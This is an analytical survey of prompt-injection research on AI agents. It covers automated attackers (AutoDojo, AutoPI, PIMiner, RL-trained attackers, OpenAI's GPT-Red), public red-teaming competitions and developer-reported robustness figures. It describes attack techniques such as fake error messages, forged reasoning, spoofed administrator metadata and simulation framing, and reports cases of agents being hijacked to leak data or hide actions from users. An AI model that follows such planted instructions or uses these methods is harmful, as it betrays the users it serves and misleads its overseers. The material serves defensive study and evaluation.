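The attacker in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) has very little information. It can put text in one place that the agent will read, such as a hotel review, and it learns only how many times the attack worked. A real attacker could learn this by counting the payments that arrive in their account. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask or which defence is running, but it knows from published research what kinds of defence exist.

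AutoDojo keeps a leaderboard of texts and their scores. In each round, a language model examines the leaderboard, guesses why some texts scored higher and what sort of defence is active, and writes one new text. The model might revise a leading text, combine two, or try a different approach from a short list. The program then tests the new text with several user requests that lead the agent to the same place, because a single success could be luck. The score is the number of requests for which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. If recent rounds have brought no improvement, the program forces a change of approach.

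On GPT-4o-mini, five defences kept the success rate of the benchmark's standard attacks near zero. AutoDojo got past all of them except Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent can make. PIGuard, for example, blocked every standard attack, but AutoDojo succeeded against it 28.0% of the time.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked much more often when the user let the action depend on the content, for instance by asking the agent to do whatever an email requests, than when the user named the action. A benchmark with mostly precise requests could therefore make an agent look safer than it would be for people who give vaguer instructions.

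AutoPI, the attacker that Damianakis and Psounis built on their PIAtlas taxonomy, has more information. It knows the user's exact task, and after each attempt it can see the agent's tool calls and visible replies. It can run either a seed-based search or a full sweep. The seed-based search starts with AgentDojo's standard attack text and rewrites it up to 600 times. The full sweep tries the standard text once, then writes a new text for each of 132 sub-techniques (the 131 in PIAtlas and one addition) and up to three variants of each text that fails. This allows at most 529 attempts per scenario (1 + 132 × 4).

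When AutoPI revises a failed text, a judge names the type of failure, such as the agent treating the text only as data, and explains it in a sentence. The judge doesn't suggest a remedy, so the attacker model must find one within the same sub-technique. AutoPI also shows the attacker model the document around the injection so that the new text can match the document's style. In one scenario, the user wanted an agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, Alice, while the attacker wanted the agent to send her a phishing link. The seventh attempt, a line on the article's page disguised as an error message, succeeded.

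### Libraries of strategies

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, argue that search methods do badly because they don't accumulate experience. They cite results on the InjecAgent benchmark in which two search methods, PAIR and TAP, succeeded against GPT-5-nano in 1% and 8% of scenarios, while RL-Hammer, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded in 96%. RL-Hammer had ten attempts per scenario and the search methods may have had a different number, so experience may not explain the whole gap.

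Their own attacker, PIMiner, stores its experience in a library of text files. Each file describes one strategy, including the targets and tasks it suits, a general pattern, examples and when it is known to fail. The library starts with only a blank template. For each scenario, a model called the router picks up to three relevant files. The attacker model then has ten attempts, and can consult those files, a summary of what worked in earlier scenarios and the history of the current one.

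After a batch of scenarios, another model updates the library. A success may add an example to an existing file, widen the range of tasks the file covers or lead to a new file. Repeated failures narrow the range, so PIMiner can learn even from a batch in which every attack fails.

People can read the library, and other attacker models can use it. When Wang, Yin and colleagues gave it to PAIR, with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the attacks, the success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 14% to 52%. The test had only 21 scenarios, but the rise from 3 to 11 successes is probably not due to chance.

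PIMiner built its library by attacking four models and then attacked nine, with Claude Opus 4.7 writing the attacks. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 86.7% of 30 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.3% against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. It succeeded in only one scenario against Claude Opus 4.5, so experience with weaker models evidently doesn't guarantee success against a more robust one.

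### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. He and colleagues describe the method behind RL-Hammer and a similar attacker, PISmith. The attacker model writes a group of texts for the same goal, and each text gets a reward r of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The method then compares each reward with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

A = (r − μ) / σ

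Training makes texts with a positive A more likely and texts with a negative A less likely. If two texts out of ten succeed, μ is 0.2 and σ is 0.4, so each success has an A of 2 and each failure an A of −0.5.

If all ten fail, their rewards are identical and the attacker model learns nothing. When each text succeeds with probability s, the probability that a group of K texts contains both a success and a failure is

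1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

When s is 5%, about 40% of groups of ten texts are useful for training, but when s is 0.01%, only about one in a thousand is. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls this the cold-start problem. RL-Hammer trains against a weak target and a strong one together to avoid this problem, but it never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-5.6 Terra, two recent OpenAI models.

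Yin and colleagues instead trained one attacker model against a sequence of increasingly robust targets. They tested it on AgentDyn's 560 scenarios, with ten texts per scenario.

| Training targets, in order | Tested against | Texts that worked | Scenarios broken within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna only (PISmith) | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
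| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra only (PISmith) | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

After learning to beat GPT-4o-mini, an easy target, the attacker could still have almost no success against Luna, which left it with nothing to learn from in the next stage. Yin and colleagues therefore check before each stage that the attacker already succeeds occasionally against the next target. This check uses far fewer resources than a failed round of training.

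The attacker was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It trained only on AgentDyn's GitHub scenarios, which were also in the final test, so the overall figures slightly overstate its performance. Against Terra, it broke 58.3% of the GitHub scenarios, 45.0% of the daily-life scenarios and 31.7% of the shopping scenarios. The daily-life and shopping figures are better evidence of what it can do in unfamiliar scenarios. It also broke 47.3% of scenarios against GPT-6 Luna without training against that model.

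These results show that a 0% attack success rate does not prove a model is safe. Attackers that had no first success to learn from scored 0% against Luna and Terra, but a small model that had practised on easier targets then succeeded against both.

### GPT-Red

GPT-Red is OpenAI's attacker, which Wallace and colleagues trained through self-play. In self-play, the attacker and the models it attacks, called defenders, train at the same time, so the opposition gets harder as the attacker improves. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Each cycle runs as follows:

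1. The program picks an environment, which consists of a conversation and a set of files, and a defender.
2. It picks an insertion point, usually the result of one tool call, and a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and revises them. It can often see what the defender did and how likely the defender was to write each word. Only the attack it finally submits counts.
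4. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the scenario's restrictions, for example by being too long or in the wrong format for a tool result. An invalid attack earns no reward.
5. The program puts a valid attack at the insertion point, and the defender continues from there.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the attacker's goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
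7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The validity check prevents GPT-Red from winning by changing something a real attacker couldn't control, such as the search tool. The rewards are asymmetric so that a defender can't earn one by abandoning the user's task.

Wallace and colleagues also tested whether revising an attack works better than starting over, which comparisons with a fixed text can't show. They had an untrained attacker model either revise its attack after each query or write the same number of independent attacks. Revising succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. The test used direct injections against a GPT-5 series model, so the size of the advantage may differ for agents.

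OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers by taking scenarios from a public competition and replacing the human attacks with new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without querying the target, and better when it could query. GPT-Red did best and substantially outperformed the humans. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack or whole scenarios that GPT-Red wouldn't consider. The comparison couldn't test this because it used existing scenarios.

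GPT-Red also found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. In a test on ten data-theft tasks against OpenAI's coding agent, it did no better than GPT-5.5 on the easy tasks but kept making progress on the hard ones after GPT-5.5 had stalled. It also succeeded against a real system, an AI-run vending machine business in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used false metadata to make its message appear to come from an administrator.

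OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In a new exercise based on the competition, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6, although the model had no outside safeguards. GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks better than those of other attackers. OpenAI also developed the attacker, the target and the test, and it has released neither GPT-Red nor its full training recipe.

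Yin and colleagues' results support that concern. About 18% of their attacker's texts worked against GPT-5.6 Terra, and ten texts were enough to break 45% of scenarios. The two teams used different scenarios and possibly different versions of GPT-5.6, so the figures don't contradict each other. But they show that one strong attacker's low success rate is weak evidence of how well another will do.

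### Comparing the attackers

Damianakis and Psounis ran AutoPI, AutoDojo, PIMiner and the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B. They couldn't include GPT-Red because it isn't public. A PIMiner attempt uses far more compute than an AutoPI attempt, so they gave each attacker in the table below the same total compute, including any training. For some attackers, the technique counts come from longer runs.

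| Attacker | Trained beforehand | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | Yes | 41 | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, seed-based search | No | 601 | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | Yes | 32 | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | No | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |

AutoDojo doesn't support AgentDojo's office environment. It broke 62.2% of the scenarios in the other three, where AutoPI's seed-based search broke 86.9%.

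AutoPI's seed-based search broke 67.0% of AgentDojo scenarios with 20 techniques, and its full sweep broke 42.9% with 31, using 529 attempts each. The seed-based search found successful attacks faster because AgentDojo's standard text was already a good starting point, and 99% of its successes kept at least one of that text's techniques. On another benchmark, IPI Arena, the same text failed in all 41 scenarios, and the seed-based search broke 12 of them while the full sweep broke 14. Starting from a proven text can therefore help a developer reach a high success rate on a familiar benchmark, but that advantage may disappear on a new one.

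Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios, PIMiner and the *Climbing the Hill* attacker each broke 5, and AutoDojo broke 4 of the 57 it could run. Damianakis and Psounis describe AutoPI's success rate as 20% to 50% higher than the other attackers', but the difference is only one or two scenarios. AgentDojo's standard text had already broken four of the 97 in a single attempt, and up to 528 further attempts per scenario added only two. AutoDojo's four successes all used the same text, which stated the attacker's request without disguise. These results are good evidence that Haiku 5.5 is hard to attack with current methods, but they can't show which attacker is best.

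A different problem with the technique counts is that AutoPI's full sweep works through the same list of techniques that Damianakis and Psounis, who also wrote PIAtlas, use for scoring. The score is the share of the list an attacker has covered, so an attacker that follows the list should do well.

They checked for this circularity in several ways. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful text three times, without being told which attacker had written it or what technique the attacker had intended. A technique counted if at least two of the three labels included it. Of 132 successes from the sweep, 97 contained the sub-technique AutoPI had requested and the other 35 did not, so the labels didn't merely repeat AutoPI's instructions.

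Damianakis and Psounis also compared the attackers at 98 successes each. The full sweep covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4, and the *Climbing the Hill* attacker 16.5. The full sweep's lead here is much smaller than 31 to 22.

A further check measured how much the attacks differed by using two models that convert text into numbers instead of the taxonomy. The full sweep's attacks were about as varied as PIMiner's under one model and less varied under the other. When the comparison excluded scenarios that the standard text could already break, AutoPI had the most varied attacks under both models.

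The full sweep therefore seems to find a wider range of attacks, especially in harder scenarios, but the difference is smaller than the headline counts imply. Repeating the comparison with a taxonomy by other researchers would be a stronger test.

### Collapse onto a few tricks

When reinforcement learning rewards an attacker only for success, the attacker writes more texts like those that worked and tries fewer alternatives. Researchers call this mode collapse. In Damianakis and Psounis's tests, more than 99% of the *Climbing the Hill* attacker's successes contained a claim of authority, and 95% argued that the agent had an obligation to comply.

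Collapse matters most when a developer uses the attacks to train a more robust model. He et al. compared RL-Hammer and PISmith on Qwen3-4B. During training, PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of its attacks and RL-Hammer in 33.39%. They then trained one copy of the model on each attacker's successful attacks. The strongest of three unseen attacks worked 47.5% of the time against the copy trained with PISmith and 27.5% against the copy trained with RL-Hammer. This is one comparison on a small model, but it shows that the attacker with the higher success rate doesn't always produce the better defence.

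Training a model on a narrow set of attacks can make it more vulnerable to others. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which adding attacks based on two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Rewarding an attacker for varied wording doesn't stop it from reusing the same trick, because it can just rephrase a sentence or add irrelevant text. PIPETTE, a system by He and colleagues, breaks successful attacks down into recurring components and gives an extra reward for an attack that the known components can't explain. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it trained against a single defender. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses reduced this, since no single trick worked on all of them.

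A search that finds more varied vulnerabilities can succeed less often. *ASPIRE* (2026) describes a red-teaming system designed to discover vulnerabilities in an open-ended way rather than improve individual attack texts. In results that Damianakis and Psounis cite from it, a search that only refined known attacks succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that only explored new attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81. A developer who wants to know what to fix would probably learn more from the second search.

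### Choosing where to attack

Most of these attackers search only for better wording. AutoDojo, AutoPI, PIMiner and the *Climbing the Hill* attacker all write text for an insertion point that the benchmark or researcher has already chosen. GPT-Red can also create images and edit small sets of files, but the program normally picks the insertion point before GPT-Red begins. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that take several turns.

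An attack in a fixed place can still be multi-vector. AutoPI's error message entered through a web page and acted through a messaging tool. But AutoPI didn't choose that combination and couldn't test whether an email or a shared document would have worked better, so its results show only how vulnerable the agent is along a route someone else selected.

*T-MAP* (2026) searches over an agent's sequences of actions. Its attacks are harmful requests in the user's own message, so they are closer to jailbreaks than to indirect injections. T-MAP keeps the best prompt for each combination of eight kinds of harm and eight attack styles. It also records how often one tool call successfully follows another, and why failures occurred. The attacker model uses this record to write prompts that lead the agent through sequences likely to work.

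After T-MAP had tried 300 prompts in each of five environments, an average of 57.8% of the 64 combinations had a prompt that led GPT-5-mini to complete the harmful task. A similar search that didn't analyse the agent's actions reached 32.5%. Fewer refusals explain only part of the gap, because when the agent didn't refuse, T-MAP's prompts led to a completed task about 66% of the time, compared with 42% for the other search. Knowing which tool calls work together therefore seems to help an attacker finish a task as well as start it. However, DeepSeek V3.2 both wrote the prompts and judged the results.

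Of the attackers described here, the one in *MUZZLE* (2026) comes closest to choosing its own vectors. It attacks web agents and looks for routes that cross several pages and applications. It identifies which parts of those pages an attacker could use, writes the injection, and revises it based on the agent's behavior. It can therefore discover a vulnerable route as well as a persuasive text. ASPIRE's count of distinct vulnerabilities doesn't show whether ASPIRE also discovers routes, because the count doesn't separately record where the text was placed.

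One reason to keep the place fixed is that searching over places takes many more runs. AutoPI's full sweep already needed about 305,000 agent runs on AgentDojo. Repeating it for five possible places per scenario could take five times as many, and searching over pairs of places would take ten times as many, since five places form ten pairs.

The benchmark also limits what an attacker can discover. AgentDojo gives the agent one request and ends the test when the agent finishes. If an attacker model wrote an instruction triggered by the user's next message, like the one that opened the windows through Gemini, the test would count the attack as a failure because no next message would come.

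## Human competitions and developers' own tests

In a public competition, hundreds of people attack the same systems for prizes. They try ideas that the organisers didn't plan for, and the organisers can record every attempt, including the failed ones. Successful attacks show that an agent can fail, but the failed attempts are needed to see how hard the attackers had to work and which step usually went wrong.

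### Where attacks on an email assistant fail

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 839 people tried to hijack a simulated email assistant. The competition ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Each attack was a single email that had to make the assistant send a fixed message to a fixed address or, on the last of four levels, send out a profit forecast from another email. The assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini or Phi-3, an open model from Microsoft. Entrants knew which defence was active and learned which steps of each attempt had worked, but they couldn't see the assistant's replies.

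The table follows the emails from the first phase.

| Stage | Emails that reached it |
|---|---|
| Submission | 371,000 |
| Retrieval into the assistant's context | 362,000 |
| No alarm from a detector | 180,000 |
| Call to the email tool | 7,200 |
| Call with the right address | 6,100 |
| Call with the right address and content | 3,000 |

Only 0.8% of the emails succeeded at every stage. The detectors flagged another 183,000, of which 21,400 produced exactly the call the attacker wanted. Detection therefore stopped 88% of the emails that would otherwise have worked. Flagged emails triggered the tool 19% of the time, compared with 4% for the rest. Disguising a command to evade a detector probably also makes it less clear to the model, though some of the unflagged emails may have been weak attacks.

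Entrants could keep trying, so these figures are less reassuring than they look. On the last level, with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried to get past Microsoft's text classifier eventually succeeded. The success rate was 32% against a language model acting as judge and 17% against all the defences together. Across all levels, successful teams first failed an average of 89 times against the classifier and 506 times against the judge. A few very long runs of failures raise these averages, which exclude teams that gave up.

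Some of the successful emails read like ordinary office mail. In one, a stressed colleague asks the reader to send a forgotten confirmation and offers pizza and beer as thanks. The first version of the text classifier caught only 60% of the first-phase emails that triggered the tool, while the judge caught 99.4%. The classifier may have missed so many because real work email is also full of instructions.

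The organisers strengthened the defences for the second phase, and nobody beat GPT-4o-mini with all of them active. They changed the classifier, the judge's prompt, the system prompt and several other parts at once, so the result can't show which change helped.

### Two competitions across many models

LLMail-Inject tested defences on two models, whereas competitions run by the security company Gray Swan have compared many models without added defences. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent simulated tools and a policy, such as not revealing one patient's records to another. Entrants could talk to the agent over several turns or plant text in the data it read. An AI judge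 ruled first, and experts from the UK government's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart ruled on difficult appeals.

More than 62,000 attempts, about 3.4%, succeeded, and every model failed in every kind of scenario it was tested in. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. Both rates exceed 3.4%, apparently because they are measured per user session, and a session can contain several attempts. Entrants chose their own methods and scenarios, so the difference is only rough evidence that indirect attacks are easier.

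*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that allowed only indirect injection. Over three weeks in late 2025, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and operating a computer through its screen, and became the IPI Arena benchmark. Each entrant controlled one piece of outside content, could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action the agent had to take.

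The agent also had to hide the attack from the user in its final reply. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and the agent has to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, code checked the action and a language model judged the reply.

The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. An attempt counted as a success only if the model both took the harmful action and hid it. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in 53% of those cases, while Opus 4.5 hid it in 24% of its cases. Counting every harmful action, hidden or not, would cut the gap between the two models from about 17-fold to about 8-fold.

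A better attacker could exceed the success rates that Dziemian and colleagues report, although they call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks because real attackers know less about their targets than the entrants did. The rates average over entrants of very different skill, and GPT-Red later broke more of these scenarios than people had.

### Strategies that people found

One entrant's attack presented the conversation as a simulation and gave the model a fake control panel for it. With only small changes, the attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In PIAtlas, the simulation would probably count as scenario framing, which is missing from all four common agent benchmarks that Damianakis and Psounis examined. Automated attackers rarely find it either. In Damianakis and Psounis's tests on AgentDojo, PIMiner and the *Climbing the Hill* attacker each succeeded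 once with scenario framing, and AutoDojo never did.

People also forged models' reasoning more than a year before OpenAI described GPT-Red doing the same. Zou and colleagues list this among the common strategies in the spring 2025 competition, along with fake system prompts and text that convinces the model a new session has begun. In the later competition, fake reasoning had the highest success rate of 27 strategies, at 4.3% of attempts, even though the organisers had switched reasoning off for most models. The next two strategies were close behind at 4.1% and 4.0%, and a few persistent entrants could have affected that order.

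### Transfer between models

In both Gray Swan competitions, attacks that beat robust models usually worked on weaker ones too. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them on all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open model, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

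The 44 attacks are a small sample, and entrants sometimes adapted an attack from one model to another, which would make transfer look more common than it is. The pattern still fits Hofer and colleagues' finding that attacks developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. A developer who tests a robust model only with attacks developed on weaker ones will probably see a low success rate even if the robust model has real weaknesses.

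Old attacks can still work on new models. When Zou and colleagues tried 4,700 attacks from their competition on 19 models, one attempt per scenario broke 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attempts broke nearly all of them for most models. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, were not in the competition. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from their competition on GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning, and 22.8% triggered the tool. On the agent benchmarks they cite for comparison, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded at most 0.2% of the time.

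### Capability and robustness

The competitions don't support Perez and Ribeiro's 2022 conclusion that more capable models are generally easier to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between attack success rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but with 13 models a correlation of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.3).

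Who trained a model seems to affect its robustness more than how capable it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Among the Claude 4.5 models, the more capable ones were more robust. Zou and colleagues found that o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. Extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally and made almost no difference to o3-mini.

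### What the developers report

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards in its products. Damianakis and Psounis describe the adaptive coding and computer-use tests as deliberately favourable to the attacker.

The card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. This may be partly a side effect of training. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic found that training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes. A website that adds text to whatever a visitor copies, as in Greshake and colleagues' example, could exploit that weakness.

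The published rates for Opus 5 give an idea of the standard that Opus 5.5 matched. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a comparison on a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injections. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt against Opus 5 and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer, and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

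The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). That is about 40 per scenario, so the test appears to replay recorded attacks rather than let an attacker adapt to Opus 5. The Opus 5.5 card warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. After their competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave developers the attacks on their own models. Any developer that trained on those attacks could score better on similar ones without becoming equally robust to new kinds.

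Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in a browser, where 3.7% of attacks succeeded without added safeguards. With safeguards that check what the model reads for injections and review risky actions before they happen, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, overstates this result, because no successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of about 2%, even for the same attacker and similar scenarios. The 3.7% is probably a share of attempts. It can't be a share of 129 scenarios, since four successes would be 3.1% and five would be 3.9%.

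Google DeepMind's safety and security report on Gemini 4 Argon compares two attackers on an earlier model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Damianakis and Psounis. Both attackers had 150 attempts at each of the same tool-use scenarios. The model withstood the general attacker in 60% of the scenarios, but withstood the attacker limited to imitated turns in only 36%. Google now rewards its automated attacker for finding different kinds of manipulation instead of new wordings for the same kind.

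OpenAI's figure of under 4% for GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 comes from a test based on the competition scenarios, run without outside safeguards. Wallace and colleagues usually show GPT-Red the user's latest message and let it query its target a limited number of times before it submits an attack. They sometimes also show it everything the target did in response to a draft attack.

The table states these results in the same terms, giving Google's figures as the share of scenarios the attacker broke. It also includes an earlier Gray Swan test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

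| Model | Attacker | Setting | What the rate counts | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition entrants | Tools, code and screens; attack must stay hidden | Attempts | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition entrants | Same | Scenarios that anyone broke | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | "Very strong" attacks | Earlier Gray Swan benchmark | Success within 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% |
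| Claude Opus 5 | Apparently recorded attacks | Later Gray Swan benchmark | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apparently recorded attacks | Later Gray Swan benchmark | Success within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser attacks | Browser, no added safeguards | Probably attempts | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser attacks | Browser, added safeguards | Scenarios | 0% |
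| GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red | Exercise based on the competition | GPT-Red's attacks | Under 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | General adaptive attacker | Tool use | Scenarios broken within 150 attempts | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker confined to imitated turns | Tool use | Scenarios broken within 150 attempts | 64% |

Opus 4.5's rates range from 0.5% to 63% across tests, so sorting the table by its last column would reflect differences between the tests more than differences between the models. GPT-5.6 looks robust against GPT-Red, with a rate under 4%, but one version has a rate of 20.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark. The two results from the later Gray Swan benchmark are comparable. They are good evidence that Opus 5 resists those particular attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but they don't show how either model would do against Google's attackers.

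### Memory, several agents and long chains

Most of these tests cover one injection that takes effect within one session. In LLMail-Inject, the attacker sent one email and had to trigger one tool call, although two of the levels also tested whether the assistant retrieved the email. Dziemian and colleagues allowed the agent several tool calls but only one turn, and they excluded attacks that escalate over a conversation. Zou and colleagues simulated memory and allowed multi-turn attacks, but their main results compare direct with indirect attacks and different kinds of violation. These comparisons don't show how much memory or extra turns helped the attacks.

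Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red alter a single tool result or a small set of ordinary files, and some of its training included several turns. They assume an attacker can't change privileged files, such as the standing instructions that a coding agent loads at the start of a session. Gadgil and colleagues planted some of their malicious rules in such files, so a low success rate for GPT-Red is not evidence about those attacks. The competition rates and GPT-Red's results also don't measure how often an injection passes from one agent to another, as Prompt Infection did, or takes effect in a later session.

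### Outside confirmation

The competitions have the most outside involvement. The UK AI Security Institute helped design the scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, and the institute and its US counterpart both received the full data. Entrants saw the models under random names, which made it harder to favour or target a particular company. However, developers also sponsored and helped design the competition, and some of their employees co-wrote the paper.

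Much less evidence confirms the developers' own figures. Gray Swan supplied the attacks for the Opus 5 comparison, so that comparison is more independent than the browser test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, among the outside evaluators that tested the model before release, but that general statement doesn't confirm the injection results. The closest academic check is Damianakis and Psounis's test of Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that was also hard to attack. For GPT-5.6, Yin and colleagues' results are less favourable than OpenAI's.

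Testing a finished product can also reveal weaknesses that a model's attack success rate doesn't measure. VentureBeat reports that PromptArmor, a security company, attacked Cowork, an Anthropic product that lets Claude work with a folder on the user's computer. A file disguised as a skill made Claude send confidential data through Anthropic's web address, which the product's restrictions allowed. The attack worked even with Opus 4.5, the model with the lowest attack success rate in Dziemian and colleagues' competition.

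## Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

No developer has yet shown that a model is immune to prompt injection, and entrants in both Gray Swan competitions hijacked every model in the test. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that developers can contain the problem but not solve it. The argument for this view runs as follows:

- A language model can act on any text in its context.
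- Nothing reliably marks which text is an instruction and which is data.
- A useful agent has to read text written by strangers.
- Therefore, some injection will always work.

A model can act on any text it reads, but a well-trained one rarely acts on text planted by an attacker, as the tests of Claude Haiku 5.5 showed. Nobody can test every possible text, so nobody can guarantee that a model will resist them all. That doesn't prove the conclusion that a successful text always exists, for every model and every task. The evidence for that conclusion is that determined attackers have kept finding one.

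An assistant that handles email or browses the web has to read text written by strangers. The strongest defences depend on separating the part of the system that reads this text from the part that decides what to do.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Suppose a website looks up customers by surname. If the program inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, the visitor can add a command of their own. A parameterised query prevents this. The developer writes the command with an empty slot for the surname, and the program sends the surname separately. The database treats anything in the slot as a value, so if a visitor types a command to delete the table, the database searches for that text as a surname instead of running it.

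The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out its position on prompt injection in a December 2025 blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C explains that a language model does not distinguish between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. A developer can put tags around a document or train the model to distrust it, but these methods add a distinction that the technology itself lacks. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. His judgement is about current models and leaves open whether a future design could keep instructions and data apart.

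Brodt and colleagues compare prompt injection with SQL injection and with attacks that insert scripts or operating-system commands. All four result from a failure to separate commands from data. But SQL, scripts and system commands are formal languages, and the same input gives the same result each time, so a developer can define exactly what counts as a command and check that a fix works. A prompt injection can be in ordinary language, an image or a sound recording, and its effect varies between runs, so the remedies for SQL injection are a poor guide to preventing it.

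David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". He therefore recommends limiting the harm it can do and not using one where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

Even a perfect equivalent of the parameterised query would not suit every agent, because users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document or email.

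### False claims that contain no command

A barrier between instructions and data also wouldn't protect an agent from lies in the data. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The agent has to decide whether the approval is real. If it ignores all such claims, it will ignore genuine approvals too.

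Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their analysis on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and what conditions govern the flow. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same factors to an agent's actions. In their account, many injections work by misrepresenting one of these factors, such as by giving a false sender or a false permission.

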